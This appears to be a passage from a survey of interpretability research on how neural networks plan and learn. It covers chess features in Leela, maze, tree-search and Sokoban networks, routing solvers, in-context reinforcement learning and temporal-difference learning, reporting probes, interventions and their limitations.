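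Lin and colleagues studied BT4, a larger Leela network than the one in the look-ahead experiments. It has 15 layers and represents each square with 1,024 numbers. Without search, it solves 99.6 per cent of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7 per cent of mate-in-five puzzles.

For each MLP, they trained a transcoder to predict the output $y$ from the input $x$:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D z + b_D.$$

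Each transcoder has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active at each square.

For attention, they used low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. An ordinary attention head moves a vector from one square to another and may do several jobs at once. A Lorsa feature moves a single number. Its strength at square $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, (w_V^\top x_j),$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention from square $i$ to square $j$ and $w_V^\top x_j$ is the number read from square $j$. The feature then adds $z_i$ times a fixed direction to the output at square $i$. Suppose a feature at h7 gives d3 an attention weight of 0.7 and reads the number 4 there. The other squares share a weight of 0.3, and each supplies 0.5. The strength is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.95, of which 2.8 comes from d3. The sum therefore shows where the information came from. Each layer has as many Lorsa features as transcoder features, and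 again only 30 are active at each square.

The sparse parts explain more than 60 per cent of the variance in the output of every module they approximate. They may therefore miss up to 40 per cent in the worst cases, which are mostly attention modules in the middle layers.

### Checking what the features mean

Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for each of 21 features and checked up to 1,000 activations per feature against it. These are some of the results:

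| What the feature seems to detect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Squares the player's own bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| A possible check along a file by an opposing rook or queen | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| An exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A threat of mate in one by the opposing queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| The starting square of the preferred move | 88.0% | 1.7% |

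High precision means the description usually fits when the feature is active. Low recall means the feature is inactive in most cases that fit the description. Recall was below 50 per cent for 10 of the 21 features. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network divides these concepts more finely than their rules do, so several features may each cover part of a concept. The single-square features in Othello have low recall for a similar reason.

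Three chess players also rated how consistent the activations of each feature were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and Lorsa features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for ordinary MLP neurons. The players saw Lorsa features without the squares that supplied the information, which probably made those features harder to recognise. These ratings suggest that sparse features are easier to interpret than neurons, but they do not show that the interpretations are correct.

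### A missed mate in one

Lin and colleagues looked for the features behind a move by changing one feature at a time in the original network. For a feature with strength $a$ and direction $d$, they added $\alpha\, a\, d$ to the activation, so setting $\alpha$ to −1 removes the feature's contribution. They measured how each change affected the probability of the move and the strengths of later features, then kept the largest effects as the "reasoning pathway" for that move.

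In the main example, White can mate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen (Qxh7+). White's bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and a black knight on g7 blocks Black's rook on f7 from recapturing. BT4 gave the mate a probability of only 28.8 per cent and ranked taking the knight with a pawn (fxg7+) higher.

Three Lorsa features carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Blocking this connection lowered the probability of the mate from 28.8 to 23.4 per cent. Setting $\alpha$ to −2 for these features lowered it to 0.7 per cent, but this reverses their contribution and so overstates how much the network normally relies on them.

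Another feature marks squares that an opposing rook covers along its row. It was active on g7 but not on h7. Copying its activation to h7, as if the rook protected that square, lowered the probability of the mate to 9.3 per cent. Several later features for queen attacks on h7 also became weaker or inactive. This fits the logic of the position, because the capture would no longer be mate if the rook could take the queen.

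The largest effect came from White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate. The table shows what happened when the researchers took the pawn off the board, and when they left it there but removed the activation of a pawn-detecting feature at g2.

| Move | Original | No pawn on g2 | Pawn feature removed at g2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+ (mates) | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| fxg7+ | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
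| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The two changes had nearly the same effect, which is good evidence that the network registers the pawn through this feature. This result doesn't explain why the pawn made the network less likely to choose the mate.

Lin and colleagues argue that the pawn made White's position look well defended and led the network to overvalue defence. Removing the pawn feature weakened a feature for queen exchanges at h3, where White's queen stands, by 37 per cent. This feature tends to be stronger when the queen is protected, so the network may have represented the queen as no longer safe and needing to move. But steering the queen-exchange feature directly, with $\alpha = -2$, raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6 percentage points. In another test, copying a feature for threatened checks from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of fxg7+ from 35.8 to 32.6 per cent.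 These effects are in the predicted direction but explain little of the 62-point increase.

The example resembles the preference for safe moves that Sandmann and colleagues found in Leela. But BT4's preferred move was a capture with check, so the example is not a clear case of choosing a quiet move over an attack.

### Separate features for competing moves

Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's top two moves. They measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 7.05 per cent, or about 13 shared features. Randomly chosen features would overlap by 0.17 per cent. The overlap was 1.63 per cent when the network strongly preferred one move, 8.39 per cent when the top two were close, and 13.7 per cent when both moves started from the same square.

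Removing a feature also affected other features for the same move much more than features for the competing move. The network seems to process candidate moves largely in parallel, which agrees with Cruz's experiments on two lines of play. The moves are separated partly because the output head scores each one from its starting and target squares. In later layers, the influential features were increasingly concentrated on those two squares. Neither the low overlap nor Cruz's results show that the network compares the positions the moves lead to.

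In one of four shorter case studies, Lin and colleagues re-examined the knight sacrifice on g6 that Jenner and colleagues had used to illustrate look-ahead. They found a group of features for a rook attack at h4, where the rook gives mate two moves later, and Lorsa features that carry this information back to g6. The case suggests that a second Leela network looks ahead, possibly using these features.

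These case studies cover a small part of what BT4 computes. Lin and colleagues checked 21 of the about 490,000 features in the network's sparse parts against rules. Some features remained hard to interpret, and language models could not reliably describe them. The researchers studied only one network and selected the positions they traced in detail. A stronger test would use the features to predict which changes to the board will alter the network's move in randomly chosen positions.

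## How do networks plan in mazes, Sokoban and routing problems?

Planning is easier to check in mazes than in chess. A chess position can have several good continuations, so it is hard to say what a network should represent when it looks ahead, but a maze without loops has only one route between any two squares. Researchers have found a map of the maze inside transformers that solve mazes, and a step-by-step method inside a transformer that finds paths through tree-shaped graphs. The best evidence that a network forms a complete plan and can change it while computing comes from one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

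### A map of the maze

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-style transformers on mazes written as lists of tokens, with one token for each square. The input lists the pairs of connected squares in random order, then the start and the target, and the model writes the path one square at a time. The model receives the whole maze in advance, unlike transformers that must learn an unfamiliar maze from their own earlier attempts.

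One model learned from corridors without forks and another from mazes with forks. On new 6 × 6 mazes with forks, the second model produced exactly the right path 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for the corridor model. The corridor model reached the target in 94.5 per cent of these mazes, but only 37.5 per cent of its paths avoided crossing walls.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained linear probes to predict every wall from the residual stream at a single token, the one that opens the path. In the model trained on forks, the probes were more than 90 per cent accurate at layer 2, though this figure is slightly inflated because the outer walls are always present. The corridor model had no clear linear map, but one of its attention heads attended mainly to squares one step away through the maze.

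The study included no interventions. Some of its other models also solved mazes well, even though linear probes could not decode a map from them, so the probes alone do not show that a model needs a map.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, found editable internal maps of the maze in two six-layer transformers. The models, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of mazes respectively. Stan learns a separate vector for each position in the token sequence, while Terry uses rotary embeddings, which build the distance between tokens into the attention scores.

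A semicolon follows each connection in the list. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's attend from the semicolon to the two squares just before it and copy information about those squares to the semicolon's position. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, one of Stan's heads mostly attends to squares of one colour and another mostly attends to squares of the other. Neighbouring squares have opposite colours, so together these two heads can pick up both ends of a connection.

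Spies and colleagues then trained SAEs on the activations after the first layer. Terry had one feature for each connection, while Stan combined a feature for the specific connection with a general one that was active at semicolons for all connections. When the researchers replaced a head's output with its average from mazes without a particular connection, the SAE features for that connection changed, so the two analyses seem to describe the same map.

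The researchers added a connection by switching its feature on at every semicolon, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. They checked whether the model's path fitted the altered maze, using 200 examples per connection. Switching features on worked better than switching them off. In Stan, switching them on worked in 35 per cent of cases, while switching them off never worked.

Stan's result provides little evidence about the features themselves, because the researchers had to test removal on mazes with an extra connection, and Stan fails when the list of connections is longer than those in training. Stan could sometimes use an extra connection added through the SAE, so its difficulty seems to come from the longer list rather than the larger map.

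Terry handles longer lists better, so its asymmetry is more informative. Spies and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on the presence of connections than on their absence. Alternatively, later layers may read the connection again from the two square tokens, which the edit does not change.

The edits show that the path depends on the map, but they don't show how the model finds that path. It could search from the start, from the target or from both.

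### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) traced the route-finding method itself in a simpler task. They trained a transformer with six layers and one attention head per layer to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. Every node except the root has one parent, and each node has at most two children. The input lists the edges and names a goal at the end of a branch, and the model must write the path from the root to the goal. It solved 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

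Suppose that the root A leads to B and C. B leads to D and E, D leads to G, and C leads to F. The goal is G. At A, the model has to choose between B and C, and nothing about either node on its own reveals which is right. Starting from G, there is no choice to make, because every node has only one parent. The model therefore works backwards:

| Layer | What the attention head does at the current position | Chain found so far |
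|---|---|---|
| 1 | copies in the goal | G |
| 2 | finds the parent of G | D, G |
| 3 | finds the parent of D | B, D, G |
| 4 | finds the parent of B | A, B, D, G |

The chain has now reached A, so the next node on the path is B. Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. It works because the first layer also copies the name of each edge's parent to the position of its child. Heads in later layers attend to the position where the last node in the chain appears as a child, and copy the parent stored there. Each layer after the first climbs one edge, so a model with $L$ layers can climb $L-1$ edges, or five here.

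The researchers tested this with causal scrubbing, the check that Bloom left for future work on his obstacle model. If the head in layer 3 writes only the node two edges above the goal, its output from any other tree with the same node in that place should work equally well. They made such swaps for each head and measured how much of the performance survived:

$$\frac{L_{\mathrm{scrubbed}} - L_{\mathrm{random}}}{L_{\mathrm{model}} - L_{\mathrm{random}}},$$

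where $L$ is the test loss and the random model gives every answer the same score. For paths of up to five edges, the result was close to 100 per cent. This is stronger evidence than an ablation, because it tests what each head contributes as well as whether the head matters.

On longer paths, the model also builds chains from other nodes in parallel. It stores them at positions it no longer uses for other purposes, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. The last layers can then join a stored chain to the goal's chain where the two overlap. Replacing the register tokens' activations with those from other trees did not change the predictions for goals up to four edges away and hardly changed them at five, but it had a large effect at greater distances.

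The last two layers also apply a rule of thumb, favouring children of the current node that have children of their own, since a dead end is unlikely to lead to a distant goal. This is often sufficient because long paths in a 16-node tree have few side branches. It would not help in the example above, where B and C both have children.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on shuffled lists of edges but analysed only inputs that list the edges from the bottom of the tree upwards. In preliminary checks, the model seemed to use similar mechanisms for other orders, but with different register tokens.

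Depth limits the model because the model has to choose each node in a single pass through its layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies a one-layer transformer that can write down intermediate steps. The transformer first writes the path from the goal to the root, then reverses it, so it uses a longer output instead of more layers.

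### A plan spread over a Sokoban board

The Sokoban network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. It stores a set of numbers for every square of the board and carries them from one move to the next. Small filters, called kernels, update each square's numbers using those of its neighbours. The network runs its three layers three times before each move.

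In Sokoban, an agent has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull them, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. The DRC learns by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting what its actions will do.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that to count as planning, an agent must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does.

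To look for such sequences, the researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The labels came from what the agent went on to do. Probes that read only the 32 numbers stored at a square in one layer did far better than probes on the raw board. The predictions from the layer probes mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows over the whole board.

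Bush and colleagues then edited these routes in handmade levels that each had a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by taking the long route.

| Route edited | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random directions, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
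| The agent's | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

The edit marked only the first step of the long route, so the agent had to work out most of it itself. The tests used 200 levels of each kind, but these were rotations and reflections of 25 designs.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less direct. In some examples, the decoded plan first follows a blocked route and then switches to a longer one that works. In others, it reassigns a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues interpret these changes as evaluation, but they did not identify the computation that rejects the first plan.

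### More time to think

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a DRC on difficult standard levels. Their probe correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. Editing the planned direction at a box's current square changed the push as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. This rose to 82.5 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without immediately trapping the box.

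When the edits stopped, the network usually returned to a better plan, which suggests that it keeps correcting its plan. This may also explain why editing one square often fails, since the other squares still hold the old route.

The researchers also gave the network thinking steps, in which it received the same observation repeatedly without moving. Six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent. The decoded plans became longer and more accurate, and the agent made fewer early pushes that made the level unsolvable.

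The network also seems to gain time to compute by sometimes walking in a circle at the start of a level, even though every step incurs a small penalty. Giving it six thinking steps eliminated about three quarters of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original course for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.

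Plans improved by 0.96 F1 points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 at matching times elsewhere. This comparison is weaker evidence because the plans were worse when the circles began, so they had more room to improve.

### How the weights extend a plan

The plan can be read directly from the network's channels, without probes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of a DRC and classified 59 as path channels. Each channel holds one number per square, and a high value in a "right" channel means that a box (or, in some channels, the agent) will move right from that square.

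Erasing the stored values of the path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing those of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing only 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

Suppose a box is in column 1 of an empty row and its target is in column 5. The network first activates "right" next to the two objects, for example in columns 1 and 4. A box pushed right from column 1 arrives in column 2, so one kernel extends the activation forwards to column 2. Another extends it backwards from column 4 to column 3, which completes the route.

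The one-square shift in these kernels matches the effect of a push, so Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as part of a learned model of how the board changes. The kernels that turn a path are weaker, so the network tends to extend paths in straight lines. Walls and other obstacles add negative values that stop the extension. The same kernels can carry these negative values back along a path and erase its last few steps, so another route can form. Where two segments conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

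To test this account, the researchers multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, which let the agent, trained only on 10 × 10 boards, solve a 40 × 40 level. They found similar kernels in four other training runs. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels and describe the network as only partly reverse-engineered.

### The next few stops on a route

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest closed tour that visits every point once. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) compares three transformers that build a tour one point at a time. AM and POMO have most of their layers in the encoder, which reads the points, and a single layer in the decoder, which chooses the next point. LEHD has one encoder layer and six decoder layers.

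AM and POMO seem to follow fixed patterns. AM tends to move anticlockwise around its starting point and POMO clockwise, and both move back and forth between outer and inner points. When the models were trained on 100 points and tested on 500 evenly scattered points, POMO's tours were 34.0 per cent longer than optimal and LEHD's were 1.6 per cent longer.

Askari and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the point that each model would choose several steps later. For LEHD, the probes were about 80 per cent accurate two steps ahead and remained informative up to four or five steps. For AM and POMO, accuracy fell sharply after the next step. Since a nearby point is likely to come soon on any good tour, they also tested LEHD's probes where the model did not move to its nearest neighbour.

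For the causal test, they took LEHD's second choice at each step and recorded the route the model would follow after it. They then adjusted the vectors $r$ of the points two to five steps along that route:

$$r' = r + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}.$$

Here $w$ is the probe's direction for that step, so the edit raises the probe's score for the point by exactly $\alpha = 5$. The edit left the vectors of the first and second choices unchanged, but the model's output still shifted towards the second choice. Edits along random directions, or to points much further along the route, had little effect.

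This is good evidence that later stops influence the choice of the next one. But the edited points are probably close to the second choice, so the edit may make the whole area more attractive instead of supporting a particular sequence. Editing nearby points that are not on the route would help distinguish these explanations.

LEHD also uses the starting point, where the tour must end, to choose the tour's general direction. When Askari and colleagues replaced the starting point's vector with that of a point on the opposite side of the current position, LEHD often visited the remaining points in something closer to reverse order, while POMO's order barely changed.

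LEHD has a deeper decoder than AM and POMO, but it also learned from solved examples, while they learned by reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore does not show that a deeper decoder causes a model to look ahead.

### Four uses of the word "planning"

The four kinds of network represent different things, and the interventions support different claims about them.

| Network | What it represents | Main causal evidence | Does it evaluate alternatives? |
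|---|---|---|---|
| Maze transformers | connections between squares | adding a connection can reroute the path | not tested |
| Tree transformer | a chain from the goal to the current node | swapping matching head outputs preserves performance | not while climbing, which involves no choice |
| Sokoban DRC | moves on squares across the board | edits reroute the agent and boxes | it revises plans, but how it judges them is unclear |
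| LEHD | the next four or five stops | strengthening later stops favours the move that leads to them | an unchosen route can affect the choice, but a comparison of routes is unproven |

Only the DRC comes close to meeting all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions. The maze transformers have a map that a planner could use, but the edits do not reveal a sequence of future moves. The tree transformer computes such a sequence, and its output depends on that sequence. But it finds the only possible path without predicting and comparing outcomes, which Bush and colleagues regard as a much simpler form of reasoning than planning. The findings on LEHD resemble those on look-ahead in Leela, where later moves influence the present one but there is little evidence of a search.

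The networks also differ in how long they can work on a plan. The tree transformer chooses each node in only one pass through its six layers, although it can climb several edges at once by joining stored chains. The DRC carries its plan from move to move, so it can keep improving the plan while the agent waits or walks in a circle. Recurrence may not be essential, though, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without it.

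Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) distinguish having a plan from searching for one. Search also requires comparing full or partial plans by their predicted outcomes. They found no sign that the DRC stores a value for each plan, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search in this sense. In their 2025 paper, they describe conflicting path segments that compete until the stronger one wins. This would be a simple form of search if a segment's strength reflected how good its predicted outcome was, but the experiments do not establish that it does.

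## What does a transformer compute when it learns a new task from its own history?

The maze transformers described so far receive a complete list of connections before they write a route, but an agent in an unfamiliar maze has to discover the layout and the reward by moving around. Some transformers trained on many related tasks can learn a new one from such experience while their weights stay fixed. They choose better actions as the record of states, actions and rewards in their context grows. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

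### Training a model to learn

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes two training recipes. One is algorithm distillation, which trains a transformer on the complete learning histories of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to predict the algorithm's next action. Because the algorithm performs better in later episodes than in earlier ones, the transformer learns to continue the improvement.

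A decision-pretrained transformer learns to predict the best action in a task from some experience of it, which may come from random behaviour. Training therefore requires knowing the best action in every training task. Neither method uses the target return that steers a decision transformer.

| Model | What the context contains | What the model learns to predict | What determines how good its actions are |
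|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | recent steps of one episode, with target returns | the recorded action | the target return |
| Algorithm distillation | episodes from an agent that is improving | that agent's next action | the stage of learning the context has reached |
| Decision-pretrained transformer | any experience of the task | the best action | how much the context reveals about the task |

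Reinforcement pretraining trains the network on many tasks with an ordinary reinforcement learning objective, without giving it a learner or best action to copy. If the network then carries out a learning algorithm, training must have produced that algorithm without an example to imitate, whereas in algorithm distillation the training data already contain one.

A proof that some set of weights performs an algorithm shows that a transformer can implement that algorithm. If a trained model makes the same choices as the algorithm, it behaves as if it used the algorithm. To show that the model actually carries out the algorithm, researchers have to examine its weights or activations.

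### Playing as well as Thompson sampling

In theory, a decision-pretrained transformer with enough capacity and unlimited training data performs posterior sampling. The classic example is Thompson sampling, a method for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options ("arms") with unknown average rewards. The agent works out how probable each possible set of averages is, given the results so far. It then draws one set at random according to these probabilities and plays the arm with the highest average in that set.

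Chen and colleagues tested two consequences of this theory. First, the order of an arm's results should not matter. If an arm has given rewards of 1, 0 and 1, the model should choose its next action with the same probabilities as if the rewards had been 0, 1 and 1. Second, the model's action probabilities should not drift in a predictable direction. If it now gives an arm a probability of 0.6, its later probabilities for that arm should also average 0.6 across many futures generated from its own predictions.

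The second test requires reward predictions, which the standard model does not make, so the researchers built two variants that do. All three models failed the first test in every setting. One variant failed the second test in every setting, and the other failed it in all but two. Yet the second variant earned almost as much as Thompson sampling when rewards were normally distributed. Redesigning the network to be unaffected by order did not remove the other violations.

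Performing about as well as posterior sampling does not show that a model follows the same algorithm. But each test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect very small deviations, so the tiny p-values do not measure how far the models are from posterior sampling. The tests examined only the models' outputs, and only on bandits, where actions do not change the agent's situation.

### Learning a maze from a random walk

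Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, examined the internals of decision-pretrained transformers trained on navigation tasks inspired by rodent experiments. Their networks have three layers and represent each token with 512 numbers. Each memory token records one transition: a state, an action, the next state and the reward. The last token is the query, which gives the agent's current state. Memory tokens cannot attend to the query, so the network computes their contents without using it.

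One task is a 5 × 5 gridworld with a reward on a hidden square. Each square has a code of 10 random numbers, and the codes change from task to task. The other is a maze shaped like a binary tree, with the reward at the end of a branch. The agent can stay, go back to the parent junction, or move to the left or right child. The test maze has seven levels and 127 places. In both tasks, the context comes from a random walk, slightly adjusted to resemble how animals explore.

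In new gridworlds, the model achieved close to the maximum return after encountering the reward once. It did better than agents trained to convergence on the same transitions with Q-learning, a standard temporal-difference method. Fang and Rajan expected this gap because the Q-learning agents had no experience of related tasks. When the context contained only a roundabout path to the reward, the transformer took the shortest route in more than 60 per cent of trials, compared with 2 per cent by chance.

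The shortcuts suggest that the network has a map. The query token's activations for all the squares, projected onto two dimensions, were disordered after one step of experience but formed a recognisable grid after 250 steps. Removing the rewards from the context hardly changed this. Squares in the same position in different gridworlds also had similar activations, despite their different codes. In the tree mazes, the map showed the main branches but not the exact layout.

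Neighbouring squares have similar codes, so the input already contains some geometry. This cannot fully explain the match with the true layout, because the match improved as the context grew.

### Neither stored values nor a route planned on demand

Model-free methods such as Q-learning choose actions from stored values. If the network did the same, its activations might contain the value of the current state. In the tree mazes, this value is $\gamma^d$, where $d$ is the number of steps to the reward and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. Linear probes could predict it only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the agent through the maze.

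The probes worked well in the gridworld, but they were more accurate when $d$ was the straight-line distance. The agent cannot move diagonally, so a diagonal neighbour is two moves away but only 1.41 squares away in a straight line. The probes were therefore probably detecting the layout of the map rather than a value learned for choosing actions. These tests would miss values stored in a non-linear form.

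A model-based method predicts where actions lead and can use these predictions to plan a route. If the network planned its route when the query arrived, it would need the transitions between the query and the reward. Fang and Rajan blocked the query's attention to memory tokens for one state at a time. Blocking states in the middle of the route barely changed the predicted action.

In the gridworld, blocking tokens near the query or the reward impaired the prediction only when done in layer 2. By that layer, probes could read both the agent's position and the angle to the reward from the query token. The network seems to choose the available action closest to that angle, without listing the squares in between. For example, if the reward is three squares to the right and one up, the angle is about 18 degrees above horizontal, so the network would choose "right".

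### One decision in a small maze

The tree-maze network needs a different method, because a straight line to the reward may lead through a wall. Suppose that junction A leads left to B and right to C, and that B leads left to D and right to E, where the reward is. The agent's random walk produces six memory tokens:

| Step | Move | Action | Reward | Is the move marked as part of the route from A to the reward? | Action that reverses the move |
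|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to C | right | 0 | no | parent |
| 2 | C to A | parent | 0 | no | right |
| 3 | A to B | left | 0 | not yet | parent |
| 4 | B to E | right | 1 | yes | parent |
| 5 | E to B | parent | 0 | yes | right |
| 6 | B to A | parent | 0 | yes | left |

Apart from the mark, the first four columns after the step number would hold only what happened. The network computes the last two. Step 3 is on the route, but its token cannot attend to later steps, so it cannot reflect the reward at step 4. The token for step 5 can combine its own move from E with the earlier reward there. The token for step 6 can then connect B to the route and retrieve from step 3 the information that "left" leads from A to B.

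The agent is now back at A and has to choose an action. Of the tokens that involve A, only the one at step 6 carries the mark, and the action that reverses that step is "left". The query can therefore get the answer from this token without retrieving the reward at step 4. At C, no token carries the mark, so the network outputs its default action, "parent". This default is usually right, since only six of the 127 places in the full maze require a left or right turn.

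Three findings support this account. Probes could decode both the mark and the reversing action from the memory tokens. When Fang and Rajan let the query in the last layer attend only to tokens involving the current state, the output was unaffected. Restricting attention further to tokens on the route did not harm the output either, but restricting it to tokens off the route did. The last layer can thus get the necessary information from memory tokens that earlier layers have already processed.

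The evidence for how the marks spread is less direct. Probes became accurate in earlier layers for the moves nearest to and farthest from the reward, and in later layers for those in between. This fits a process that links moves outwards from the reward, but the researchers did not trace that process through the weights or move a mark to another branch to see whether the agent would follow it. The account also doesn't explain how the network would choose "left" if the walk had ended at step 4, since no token involving A could then carry the mark.

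Fang and Rajan conclude that the network uses neither standard model-free nor standard model-based learning. Their tests rule out planning a full route at the query token, but linking moves backwards from a reward is also a form of planning. The network seems to do this linking in advance in its memory tokens, which store the result alongside the record of past experience. The tree transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues studied stored partial routes in a similar way. Fang and Rajan's main analysis covers only the best training run for each task.

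### Temporal-difference learning, one layer at a time

A separate line of theory asks whether the layers of a transformer could carry out temporal-difference (TD) learning. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the method updates $V(s)$, its estimate of the discounted reward that will follow $s$:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,].$$

If $V(s)$ is 2, $V(s')$ is 4, $r$ is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.5, the new $V(s)$ is 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 4 − 2) = 3.3. The TD error is the amount in brackets, 2.6.

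Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved that each layer can perform one such update using all the transitions in the context. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who tested redundant return-to-go tokens.) They estimate values as $w^\top\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of features of the state, and layer $\ell$ has the effect of changing $w$ to

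$$w_{\ell+1} = w_\ell + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\left(R_{j+1} + \gamma w_\ell^\top\phi_{j+1} - w_\ell^\top\phi_j\right)\phi_j.$$

Each memory token contains the features of two successive states and the reward between them. Since $w$ starts at zero, the reward is also the first TD error. Each layer replaces this entry with the TD error under the new $w$, while the query token accumulates the value estimate. The network never stores $w$ explicitly. This construction also uses memory tokens as a workspace, but they hold TD errors instead of marks on a route.

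The proof uses linear attention, which omits the softmax. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to standard attention, where each state's update is an average of TD errors weighted towards similar states. The proof that the estimates converge requires more than $(1+\gamma)/2$ of each state's attention to be on visits to that same state. For $\gamma$ = 0.9 this is 95 per cent, which allows little learning from similar states.

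Both constructions estimate values for a fixed policy and do not choose actions. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) constructs a layer that performs the updates of SARSA and actor-critic, algorithms that also improve the policy. The layer outputs new parameters, which an outside program uses to act and collect the next trajectory. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) also relies on weights set by hand, for example to copy each reward to a later token.

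### Do trained networks do this?

Very small transformers can learn to implement temporal-difference (TD) learning if their training tasks vary enough. Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer to predict values in 4,000 randomly generated tasks. All the layers shared two 9 × 9 weight matrices, and nothing forced any entry towards the construction that implements TD learning. Averaged over 30 training runs and rescaled, the learned matrices closely matched that construction, even though the same architecture can also implement another method, residual gradient. The match did not appear when the features or the transition probabilities were fixed.

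This is evidence about the network's internals, since the weights specify the update. The later results are less clear. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern with softmax attention, but they fixed some weights in advance and showed the point in training where the match was best. Liang and Lai also recovered the weights of their construction, but they had trained the network to reproduce the algorithm's updates, so the algorithm was already built into the training targets.

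The evidence from a much larger model is indirect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had the language model Llama 3 70B play a game of two successive left-or-right choices. One sparse autoencoder feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD errors of a Q-learning model fitted to Llama's choices. Switching it off lowered Llama's rewards and made its choices less like Q-learning. Switching off the feature least correlated with TD errors did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning.

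The intervention shows that the feature matters for the task. But a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variance, and a general signal of surprise at a reward would also resemble a TD error. Demircan and colleagues did not trace how Llama would compute the error or use it to update a value.

The TD construction also fits the tree-maze network poorly. If every state has its own separate feature, each layer can pass information about a reward back by only one step. Three layers could therefore assign values only to states within three steps of the reward, which is roughly the range in which Fang and Rajan could decode them. But the network must turn correctly at the root, six steps from the reward. Overlapping features could spread values further, but the marked memory tokens explain the turn more directly. The tree-maze network was also trained to name the best action,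 whereas the TD network was trained to predict values, so there is no reason to expect both to use the same algorithm.

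## What has been found in agents that act from camera images?

Most of the game and maze networks described so far received exact symbols, such as the name of a move or the contents of a square. An agent that acts from camera images has to recognise objects and locate them, so its mistakes may come from misreading the scene. Researchers have found activations that change how a robot arm moves and, in a few experiments, which object it picks up. It is harder to tell whether these activations represent general concepts or movements and scenes that the network memorised in training.

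### A Minecraft agent with six seconds of memory

Video PreTraining (VPT) is an agent with 250 million parameters that plays the video game Minecraft from the screen image, using the same keyboard and mouse actions as a person. It first learned to imitate 70,000 hours of human play, then learned to make a diamond pickaxe through reinforcement learning. A successful attempt takes 3 to 10 minutes, but the agent's transformer receives only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds.

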